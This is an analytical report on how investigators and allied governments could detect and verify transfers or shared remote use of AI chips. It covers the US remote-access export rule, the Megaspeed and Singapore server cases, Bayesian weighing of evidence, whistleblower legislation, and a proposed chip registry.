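EuroHPC has a separate scheme for companies that develop AI. When it opened in 2025, it offered up to 5,000 chip-hours to beginners and up to 50,000 to more experienced users, and companies could compete for larger amounts. B's monthly share would be 146 times the 50,000-hour limit. In October 2025, EuroHPC also selected 13 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Serbia, to host "antennas", national centres whose users get remote access to an AI supercomputer in another country. The announcement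 did not give each country a fixed number of chip-hours.

Britain and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2024, agreeing to explore ways to give researchers and companies in both countries access to computing power and to share capacity with other like-minded countries. The British announcement included no number of chips or hours and no names of users, which is unsurprising for an exploratory agreement.

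Open scientific schemes normally disclose which countries take part, and some also disclose the users and the time awarded. They seldom publish how much of that time each project used. If country A's science ministry claimed that country B's access was part of an ordinary research programme, an investigator could reasonably ask for a list of projects. Defence ministries that share computers have no comparable practice of publishing these details.

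### The US rule on remote access

The November 2026 rule on remote computing is § 744.24 of the EAR. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips or servers knowing that they are destined for a data centre that provides, or is expected to provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" restricted companies. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

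The threshold of about 750 H100s, or 94 of A's servers, applies to capacity regardless of how long it is used. On a plain reading, a restricted company would exceed it by using 1,000 H100s for one day but not by using 700 all year, which would provide more than 250 times as many chip-hours. An operator would therefore need to know the maximum number of chips a customer can use at once, as well as the customer's total bill.

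An allied government's own use does not trigger § 744.24, but use that benefits a restricted company could. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" in the rule to cover cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. If B's ministry used A's chips to train a model for a Chinese company, A might need a licence even though its customer was an ally.

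#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the access provided through "linked data centers", which are facilities connected by a physical or digital network so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

This could affect a pool that A and B run together. Suppose each has a data centre that lets the same Chinese-owned company use 400 H100s, or 6.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the two sites operate as one pool, the total is 12.8 million TPP and the rule applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear under the rule whether operators must also add together the access they give to different restricted companies.

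#### Customer checks and later changes of use

A supplier must ask about the data centre's customer checks, which cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre does not provide enough information and the supplier goes ahead anyway, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use. These checks should leave a file on B, but its purpose would be to show that B is not a restricted customer. The rule does not require the data centre to send BIS a list of its allied users.

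The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a later switch to restricted computing as an in-country transfer. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Filing an application by then is not enough.

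An operator that needs a licence cannot use licence exception GOV instead, because § 744.24 allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise (National Law Review, 2026). Operators do not need a licence if they provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, and report this to BIS. For everything else, BIS reviews applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not published the factors it will consider or explained what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending at the deadline.

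A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security required certain licence applicants to list remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there. None of these eight places is a US ally. The conditions on individual deals may go further. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration has applied enhanced controls and customer checks through agreements with particular countries and in individual cases. An investigator should therefore check whether any conditions attached to A's own chips require A to report B's access, even though § 744.24 does not.

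### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawyers dispute whether BIS had the authority to regulate remote computing. Before the rule appeared, Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued that the Export Control Reform Act covers only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these. BIS used to take that view of computing services.

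The new rule partly avoids this objection by regulating the hardware. BIS clearly has authority over the export of a server and can make the licence depend on the server's intended use. Its legal position is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes, because it then has to treat a new service as a transfer of the hardware. WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

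The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. It would give BIS authority to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that the bill had not become law. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

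The Act's stated aim is to restrict access by foreign adversaries. It would strengthen the legal basis for rules like § 744.24, but BIS would still have to write another rule to require a licence or a report for an ally's access.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows why knowing where chips are may not be enough. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. The newspaper said that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

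Megaspeed said it complied with the law, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its chips. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud of a kind US rules allowed. The newspaper reported an investigation, which does not establish that either company broke the law.

Nvidia's visits could help show that the chips were where they should be, but could not by themselves show who was running jobs on them. That would take customer contracts, bills and job records. Even proof that a Chinese company had used the chips would not have settled whether the law was broken, because renting computing time to Chinese companies appeared to be lawful at the time, according to National Law Review.

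BIS now disputes that reading of the earlier rules. Since 2023, a different section, § 744.23, has restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" from Macau or a D:5 country. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS says this phrase always covered exports to a data centre in a third country if such an entity was the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning the entity used more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover the sale of computing services, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

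If BIS is right, the legality of a past export can depend on a record of who used the chips. Suppose an operator in a third country bought 12,000 chips for a data centre in 2024, expecting a Chinese company to use 5,000 of them and local customers the rest. The Chinese company's share would be 42 per cent, which is below BIS's threshold. If the operator had expected the company to use 7,000, its share would be 58 per cent and the export would have needed a licence. An inspector could not distinguish the two cases by counting the chips, because there would be 12,000 in both.

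### Evidence that could reveal shared use

An investigator can look for shared use in four kinds of record, all of which are hard to obtain without cooperation from A or a company that works for it.

| Evidence | Who would have to cooperate | Already demonstrated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and billing records | A's operator, with A's permission | Schedulers log users, jobs and chip-hours | Routine disclosure of foreign users to a third government |
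| Network traffic | The data centre or a network company, unless C collects the data secretly | Networks record addresses, times and volumes | Estimating an ally's share of a machine from its traffic |
| Third-party audit | A and its operator, and preferably B | Auditors check data centres' security and finances | Auditing chip-hours by the user's government |
| Chip-level workload records | The chipmaker, A's operator and the user | Chips report how busy they are | Tamper-resistant logs that let an outsider verify a training run |

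#### Allocation and billing records

The operator's records are the most direct evidence, and C would need no new technology to read them. They can show which project used which servers, when, and for how long. C should check that the records are complete, because A could delete B's entries.

One test is to account for all the chip-hours in a month. If domestic projects used 20 million of the 29.2 million chip-hours and the operator attributes 2 million to repairs and idle time, 7.2 million are unaccounted for. A could try to hide B's use by reporting those hours as idle, but idle servers draw much less power. If an idle server uses 3 kilowatts instead of 10.2, idling 1,250 servers, a quarter of the machine, should reduce demand by 9 megawatts before cooling. A steady electricity reading would contradict A's report.

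A false name is harder to detect than a missing entry. A's researchers could submit jobs on behalf of B's team, and the log would show only domestic users. In joint projects, it can be unclear which country a job is for even when everyone is honest, since researchers from both may need the same result. Bills can also hide who uses the chips. If A's ministry rents chips from a cloud company and gives B the passwords, the company's invoice names only A's ministry. If A provides the time free of charge, there may be no invoice.

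#### Network traffic

B's researchers have to connect to A's machine, so network records may show repeated contact between the two. Network companies commonly record the addresses, time and amount of data for each connection, without reading the contents. An intelligence service might obtain similar information without permission.

The amount of data transferred is a poor measure of the amount of computing done. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 13 hours. The trained 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 140 gigabytes and could be sent in less than two minutes. B could therefore use 7 million chip-hours while keeping the connection busy for less than a day.

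B could also send the data on disks, or use a public dataset that A already has. Ordinary scientific projects, such as astronomy and climate research, can move far more data with far fewer accelerators. Private networks and relay servers can hide B's address. Traffic records are therefore better for confirming a suspected connection at a particular time than for estimating how many chips B used.

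#### Audits by a third party

An auditor can compare records that A would have to falsify together to hide shared use, including the agreement with B, the list of accounts, the scheduler's log, the bills and the electricity readings. The auditor could also interview staff. To protect the details of the research, the auditor could tell C only each government's total use of the chips.

If A lets B use the whole machine for one block lasting a quarter of each month, the auditor can closely examine a random sample of hours instead of all of them. A sample of 11 hours has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one from B's turn. The auditor can then trace every job that ran in the sampled hours back to a person and a contract. As with physical inspections, A must not know in advance which hours the auditor will choose, and it must preserve the logs for the whole month.

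Cloud companies commonly hire independent firms to check their security, but those firms do not normally report which governments used the chips. The January 2026 BIS rule required a third-party laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of chips before export, but this does not show who uses the chips later. To detect shared use, an auditor would need access to customer identities, which operators usually promise to keep confidential.

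#### Records from the chips

Monitoring software can already show how busy each chip is and how much power it uses. This can expose false claims of idle time, but a chip running B's job looks much like one running A's. To tell them apart, the software would have to match each reading to a job and a user, and the investigator would again have to rely on the operator's records.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, chips would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would later give a verifier a record of the training run, and the verifier would repeat small parts of the run to check that the fingerprints matched. This could help show what a group of chips had trained and how much computing the run required. The method depends on the developer's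 cooperation and on firmware that protects the fingerprints, and it does not identify the government that asked for the model.

Some security features make shared use harder to monitor. The H100 supports confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and keeps the operator from reading it while the chip is working. The chip can sign a report that proves its identity and security settings, but the report does not show what the job is. A defence ministry in B would have good reason to insist on this protection before using A's machine. A's operator could then honestly tell C how many chip-hours B had used without knowing what B had done with them.

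## Judging the evidence for a suspected transfer

An investigator rarely has a document that proves a transfer of AI chips. More often, the evidence is a few partial signs, such as a gap in the trade figures, a drop in electricity use, and some chips that reply from the wrong country. These signs are easy to overrate because several may have the same innocent cause. A careful investigator writes down the exact claim, estimates how likely each sign would be if the claim were true and if it were false, tests the innocent explanations, and only then combines the evidence.

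### Stating the claim

The claim "A is secretly supplying B with AI chips" is too vague to test. "In March, A shipped 1,250 eight-chip H100 servers to B's defence ministry" is better because it gives the route, number, date and recipient. The route matters most because different routes can have opposite effects. Shipping the servers should reduce A's electricity use by about 15 MW, whereas sharing idle chips could increase it. An investigator who hasn't specified a route could treat either change as evidence of a transfer.

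The next step is to estimate the probability of seeing each sign if the transfer happened and if it didn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sign supports the claim that the transfer happened. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Sign | Probability if A shipped the servers | Probability if A did not | Likelihood ratio |
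|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between A's and B's customs figures | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Fall in power use at A's data centre | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Unexplained change of location for a few dozen of A's chips | 60% | 3% | 20 |

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If A's power use had stayed the same, the ratio would be 40 per cent divided by 80 per cent, or 0.5, which would halve the odds that A shipped the servers. An investigator who records only the signs that appear will therefore overestimate the probability of a transfer.

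### Testing the innocent explanations

| Innocent explanation | What it can look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of faulty units | Chips leave A for repair, and their serial numbers disappear from its list | Match each departure to a repair record and a replacement chip |
| Retirement of old chips | Servers vanish and power use falls | Check the servers' age and the disposal firm's certificates, and watch for the same chips replying elsewhere |
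| Commercial resale | A's chips turn up in B | Follow the invoices to the final user, and check whether A chose that user in advance |
| A's own sites abroad | A's chips reply from B | Find out who runs the site, who has accounts there and whether the shipping papers still name A as owner |
| Delayed deliveries | A has fewer servers than it ordered | Ask the supplier for the delivery schedule and serial numbers, then check again after the promised date |
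| Reclassified trade codes | Recorded exports of servers jump or collapse | Add up all the likely codes, and see whether trade with other countries changed in the same month |

An innocent explanation has to fit the quantity and the date, as well as the type of sign. At the failure rate Avellar cites, repairs would take more than 55 years to account for 10,000 missing chips. Delayed deliveries could explain a shortage of 1,250 servers lasting a few months, but not if the supplier's records show that it delivered those servers to B.

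A could also use some explanations to hide a transfer. It could falsely record servers as retired, or sell them to a dealer who has already agreed to pass them on to B's ministry. The value of a disposal certificate or an invoice as evidence therefore depends on how independent the issuing firm is.

Power use also commonly falls because the chips have less work to do. The operator's job records would show this, if A is willing to share them. Without those records, the investigator can wait to see whether power use recovers, as it will after a seasonal lull but not if the servers have gone to B.

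### Combining the signs

The usual way to combine signs is to multiply the odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio of each sign:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 1 per cent that A made this transfer. The odds are 1 to 99, and if the three signs are independent,

(1/99) × 4 × 3 × 20 ≈ 2.42

Odds of 2.42 to 1 are a probability of 2.42/3.42, or about 71 per cent. But if the customs mismatch and the fall in power use share one cause and together count only 4,

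(1/99) × 4 × 20 ≈ 0.81

and the probability is about 45 per cent. The signs are the same, but A has gone from probably having made the transfer to probably not having made it.

Two signs of a transfer can be no stronger evidence than one if they share another possible cause. Suppose that if A made no transfer, there is a one-in-three chance that it was selling off old servers. In a sell-off, each sign has a 60 per cent chance of appearing. Without a sell-off or a transfer, neither appears. Each sign therefore has a 20 per cent chance of appearing if there was no transfer, as in the table of likelihood ratios. If the signs were independent, both would appear in 4 per cent of such cases (0.2 × 0.2). Because they share a cause, both appear in 12 per cent (1/3 × 0.6 × 0.6). If A did ship the servers, both appear in 48 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.6). The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore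 48/12 = 4, the same as for the stronger sign alone (0.8/0.2). Treating the signs as independent would give 48/4 = 12.

"A made no transfer" covers several possibilities, including retirement, resale and late delivery. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) considers cases with several rival hypotheses like these. If the signs are independent both when a hypothesis is true and when it is false, at most one of them can change that hypothesis's probability. An investigator who lists several innocent explanations therefore can't simply assume independence and multiply. It is safer to estimate how likely the whole set of signs would be under each explanation.

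The same problem arises with news reports. Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) discusses this example and adds that two different papers relying on one wire report would be better evidence than two copies, but weaker than two independent reports. Investigators should trace every report of a chip transfer back to the person, document or dataset it came from.

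Correlation can also strengthen a case. If B's customs figures suggest 1,250 extra servers in March, and A's power use falls that month by the amount those servers would draw, the match is hard to explain by chance. Together, the two findings could then count for more than 12, but only after the investigator has ruled out a sale of the same servers to a private company in B.

The likelihood ratios are guesses. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* deals with this by calculating upper and lower bounds. If the ratio for the change of location could be anything from 5 to 40, and the other two signs have a combined ratio of 4, the probability that A made the transfer is between 17 and 62 per cent.

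The starting probability has an even larger effect.

| Starting probability | Three independent signs | First two signs together count 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 7% |
| 1% | 71% | 45% |
| 10% | 96% | 90% |

There is no good record of how often allies transfer chips to each other, so nobody can say which row is right. Two investigators could interpret every sign the same way and still disagree about whether A made the transfer, because they started from different probabilities. They should publish those probabilities so that others can see where they differ.

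A probability of 45 per cent justifies asking A for an inspection but not accusing it publicly. If inspectors chose 11 servers at random from A's complete list and found them all present, the chance that A had shipped a quarter of its servers would drop from 45 to about 3 per cent. If several were missing, the inspectors would still have to rule out that they had been retired, resold or moved to A's own sites abroad.

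### What each observer could find out

The tables compare the methods for three observers. "Establish" means the method could show what happened with little room for an innocent explanation, "suspect" means it could give only a partial sign, and "not see" means it would normally give no sign. All three tables assume that B is in a licence-free destination. They omit witnesses and documents because a well-placed witness or a genuine agreement could establish any of the four routes for any observer.

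The first table is for the US government, with the powers it has in December 2026. It assumes that a redirected order leaves from the United States.

| Method | Shipment | Change of holder in place | Redirected order | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files and export filings | Not see | Not see | Suspect | Not see |
| Trade, sales and power estimates | Suspect | Not see | Suspect | Not see |
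| End-use checks | Suspect | Suspect | Not see | Not see |
| Location checks | Not see | Not see | Not see | Not see |
| Records of use and network traffic | Not see | Suspect | Not see | Suspect |

The location row could change if Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department keeps the optional record of chips' locations and users. The last row depends on secret intelligence because A has no general duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about allied users. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help, which suggests it considers the agencies' current methods inadequate.

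A third ally, C, could learn more than Washington could if A and B both gave it access to their sites, chips and job records. The next table assumes C has this access.

| Method | Shipment | Change of holder in place | Redirected order | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files and export filings | Not see | Not see | Not see | Not see |
| Trade, sales and power estimates | Suspect | Not see | Suspect | Not see |
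| Inspections, with the maker's delivery records | Establish | Suspect | Establish | Not see |
| Location checks | Establish | Not see | Suspect | Not see |
| Records of use | Suspect | Establish | Not see | Establish |

Without that access, C would have only trade and power estimates and its own intelligence. A government can lose track of chips even when it has been asked to watch for them. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Washington asked Malaysia to make sure that servers with Nvidia chips reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

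An outside researcher has the least to work with.

| Method | Shipment | Change of holder in place | Redirected order | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files and export filings | Not see | Not see | Not see | Not see |
| Trade, sales and power estimates | Suspect | Not see | Suspect | Not see |
| Inspections, location checks and records of use | Not see | Not see | Not see | Not see |

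In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how well different methods find AI data centres of different sizes. B's 10,000 chips are almost exactly at the size below which satellite images stop being reliable. At that size, about 10 MW, a site needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In the tests they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. If B put 1,000 chips in each of ten buildings, the cooling equipment would look like that of a hotel or supermarket. Scher and Thiergart also think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

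Electricity data have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can draw that much power day and night. Sales records can identify chips' owners more often than their locations. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million are 450 times B's share, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them.

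Researchers can sometimes identify much smaller flows when they have data on individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 4 per cent of the $350 million that B's servers might cost. Shipment-level customs records can be bought for some countries, but many allied governments publish only monthly totals.

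Most researchers cannot get shared access. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

### Insiders, journalists and auditors

People who know about an arrangement can reveal what the other methods miss, though a tip may not establish where the chips ended up. An anonymous tip led Singapore's authorities to arrest three men in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*. Prosecutors charged them with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would ultimately use the servers, which had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said the government did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia and had asked Malaysia and the United States for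 more information.

Journalists have also uncovered remote or temporary use of chips that never moved. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government then began checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). Customs statistics and location checks would have shown nothing unusual, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

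Physical evidence can have the same effect as a leak. According to IAPS, Huawei used front companies to buy more than 2.9 million pieces of AI chip silicon from TSMC, and the authorities found out only after an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work. For a transfer between A and B, the equivalent would be finding a server in B whose serial number the maker had assigned to A. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that inspecting even one site in a hidden network can expose the rest, and that financial and procurement records are well suited to finding such networks.

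#### The missing chips at Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that a strong lead can still be far from proof. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Nvidia's staff had catalogued servers containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is five times the transfer in the example.

The innocent explanation is that the other chips were in storage. According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that the chips had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. Counting the stored chips by serial number would have tested this explanation directly.

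Tom's Hardware, Thairath Online and other outlets covered the gap, but their articles relied on Bloomberg's investigation, whose import figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. An investigator should count all this coverage as one piece of evidence.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China. It treats the Megaspeed allegation cautiously, allowing for the possibility that none of the company's missing chips were diverted. For the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors have issued an indictment, it assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. It also separates evidence of chips leaving legal channels from evidence of chips on sale in China, because some chips probably appear in both.

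Epoch's middle estimate, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the chips that smugglers divert. The detection rate for lawful transfers between allies could well be lower. Catching one smuggler can expose years of earlier deals, but prosecutors have no crime to investigate when two ministries transfer chips legally, and few officials will risk their careers to reveal a legal arrangement.

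#### Weighing a leak

A leaked document can also be false, and a rival state might forge one to divide two allies. It is stronger evidence if it contains details that a forger would struggle to know, such as serial numbers, delivery dates or a reference to another document that investigators can find independently. A witness who unpacked the servers is more reliable than one who heard about them in a meeting. Two witnesses who read the same memo count as little more than one.

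Public auditors are well placed to find a transfer because they can demand inventories, contracts and payment records without waiting for a leak. A national audit office that checks a ministry's asset register against the servers in its data centre might find that 1,250 are missing, or that they are still there but assigned to a foreign user. Auditors often publish their reports, though they may leave out military details. They may not examine computers at all if they have other priorities that year.

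### Whistleblowers under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations to BIS, on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill in April, by 43 votes to 1 according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* dates the last action on the Senate bill to 21 May. The bill, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if it is not law by 3 January 2027.

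The Senate text (Congressional Record, 2026) would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any fine that the government collects because of their information. The programme is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting financial violations, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Foreigners would be eligible, and people could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to receive an award. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

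Someone who reported a lawful transfer would receive no award, because there would be no fine to share. The bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives Commerce information about a "possible violation" of the export rules. An employee in A who honestly suspected that a shipment needed a licence could therefore be protected from retaliation even if no licence was necessary. An employee who knew that the transfer was legal and objected only to its secrecy would probably not qualify.

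Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The bill covers reports to the employer, law enforcement and Commerce, but does not list the press or a foreign legislature. Commerce would have to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, with some exceptions, and the bill does not require it to publish what it learns. An employee who wanted to inform A's parliament would need protection under A's own law, which may not provide it. British law, for example, protects reports of crimes and breaches of legal duties, but the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make it an offence for an official to disclose defence information without authority.

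The bill would be more useful if the transfer were illegal. Suppose a British contractor shipped the 1,250 servers to a ministry in Singapore without the required licence. IAPS says BIS can impose fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $700 million for $350 million of servers. An award could be between $70 million and $210 million, but only if the government collected the whole fine. IAPS warns that penalties are harder to enforce against companies with no presence in the United States and may require diplomacy with their governments. Washington would probably find it even harder to fine an allied ministry.

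Compliance staff and internal auditors are the people most likely to notice missing servers, but they could not normally receive an award for reporting what they learned in their jobs. An exception would apply if they had reported the problem to a supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. They would also be exempt from the restriction if they reasonably believed that the organisation was obstructing an investigation, or that a report was necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

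## Designing an agreement to report and verify transfers

No general rule obliges allies to tell each other when they reallocate AI chips, so they have to rely on leaks and incomplete evidence. They could agree to create one. Researchers have already worked out the main parts of such an agreement, mostly for rivals such as the United States and China, which would expect each other to cheat. Allies could manage with fewer inspections and simpler technology but would need many of the same records.

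Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and they concede that there is no political will for such a treaty. But their rules for registering and moving chips would also work without a halt, so allies could adapt them.

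### Terms of the agreement

The right-hand column of the table gives invented rules for three allies, A, B and C.

| Term | Draft treaty for rivals | Possible rule for allies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Government holdings above 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Starting declaration | Within 120 days | Within 120 days, including undelivered orders |
| Registry updates | At least every 90 days | Every 90 days and after each transfer |
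| Notice of a transfer | At least 14 days before, and subject to approval | At least 14 days before, with no approval needed |
| Shared access | Report and approval before any training run above 10²² operations | Report if an ally gets 1,000 chips at once or 1 million chip-hours in a quarter |
| Inspections | Continuous monitoring, plus challenge inspections of suspicious sites | A random sample every year, plus one visit at short notice |
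| Discrepancies | Challenge inspection, if the treaty's executive council approves | Explanation within 7 days, proof within 30, then a joint inspection |

The draft treaty sets a low threshold to prevent secret training runs. Three of A's eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Allies who only want to know about transfers of thousands of chips can set a much higher threshold. They should measure it in total processing performance, so that it covers new chip models. They should also add up transfers over a year, because otherwise A could stay under the threshold by sending B 900 chips at a time and never report any.

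The starting declaration matters because later registry entries build on it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could declare their largest sites within 10 days and smaller ones later, though the delay would give governments more time to hide chips. The declaration should also list chips that a government has ordered but not received. Otherwise, one government can redirect an order to another without changing any entry in the registry.

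Each server needs an entry with its chips' identifiers and separate fields for owner, authorised user and location. If a server changed hands without moving, its entry would show a new owner or user at the same address. Serial numbers are easy to fake, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure identifiers would take one to three years. The draft treaty also counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, which would stop A from recording servers as scrap and sending them to B.

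The rule for shared access needs two limits because B could use many chips briefly or fewer chips for a long time. At 7.3 million chip-hours a month, B would use about 22 times the quarterly limit each quarter. To apply the rule, A's operator would log each user's jobs. Scher and Thiergart think governments could introduce simple logs like this within a year, but note that an operator could split one large job into several small ones. Splitting jobs matters less here because the rule adds up all the jobs an ally runs.

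### One transfer, entry by entry

Suppose A owns 5,000 servers and B owns 1,000, and A sells 1,250 of its servers to B. The registry records where each server is and who holds it.

| Date | Entry | Servers in A | In transit | Servers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A and B make their starting declarations | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 March | A gives notice of the sale and lists 1,250 servers | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
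| 15 March | A records the dispatch | 3,750 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 22 March | B confirms that 1,248 servers have arrived | 3,750 | 2 | 2,248 |
| 27 March | A finds the other two in its repair workshop and corrects the dispatch record | 3,752 | 0 | 2,248 |
| 10 April | C inspects a random sample in both countries and finds every server | 3,752 | 0 | 2,248 |

The total is 6,000 servers on every date. A can't remove servers from its account without moving them to another account or certifying their destruction, and B can't add any without saying where they came from. The two missing servers stay listed as "in transit" until A explains them.

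The other routes would change different fields. If B took over the servers without moving them, its defence ministry would replace A's ministry as the authorised user, and the address would stay the same. If A redirected an order, 1,250 servers would move from A's list of undelivered servers to B's. Under shared access, no server's entry would change, but A would report B's chip-hours for each quarter. C would still depend on A's operator to name B as the user, and would need to audit the job logs to check this.

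### How soon governments could do this

Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year, because owners would only have to tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates registries as feasible in the near term. But Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Allies may be much less determined, so negotiating the agreement could take longer than building the registry.

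Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, and five included reports on how much computing power each party used. This suggests that specialists regard a registry as basic, though the proposals are not fully independent, since Scher is the lead author of two. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose also tracking key components and the customers who use the chips. They want to be able to pause dangerous training runs worldwide, which requires more information than reporting a sale between two allies.

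Verification is harder if a party may lie. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
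- national intelligence work

The last three could start with relatively little preparation, so allies could use interviews and whistleblower protection to supplement the registry from the beginning. The first three need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers have done that work. Their RAND working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review, and it is about verifying which models, data and code the chips run, whereas C only needs to know which government is using them.

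The main remaining gap is undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips to registered sites, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Finding existing chips at small undeclared sites is much less reliable, so C would need the chipmakers' delivery records to check A's declaration.

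### What nuclear accounting offers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear accounts much as C would check A's servers. Baker explains that most countries have to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and that inspectors regularly verify the declarations. Under the standard agreement, a state normally notifies the agency of a large export at least two weeks before preparing it for shipment. The draft AI treaty has almost the same notice period.

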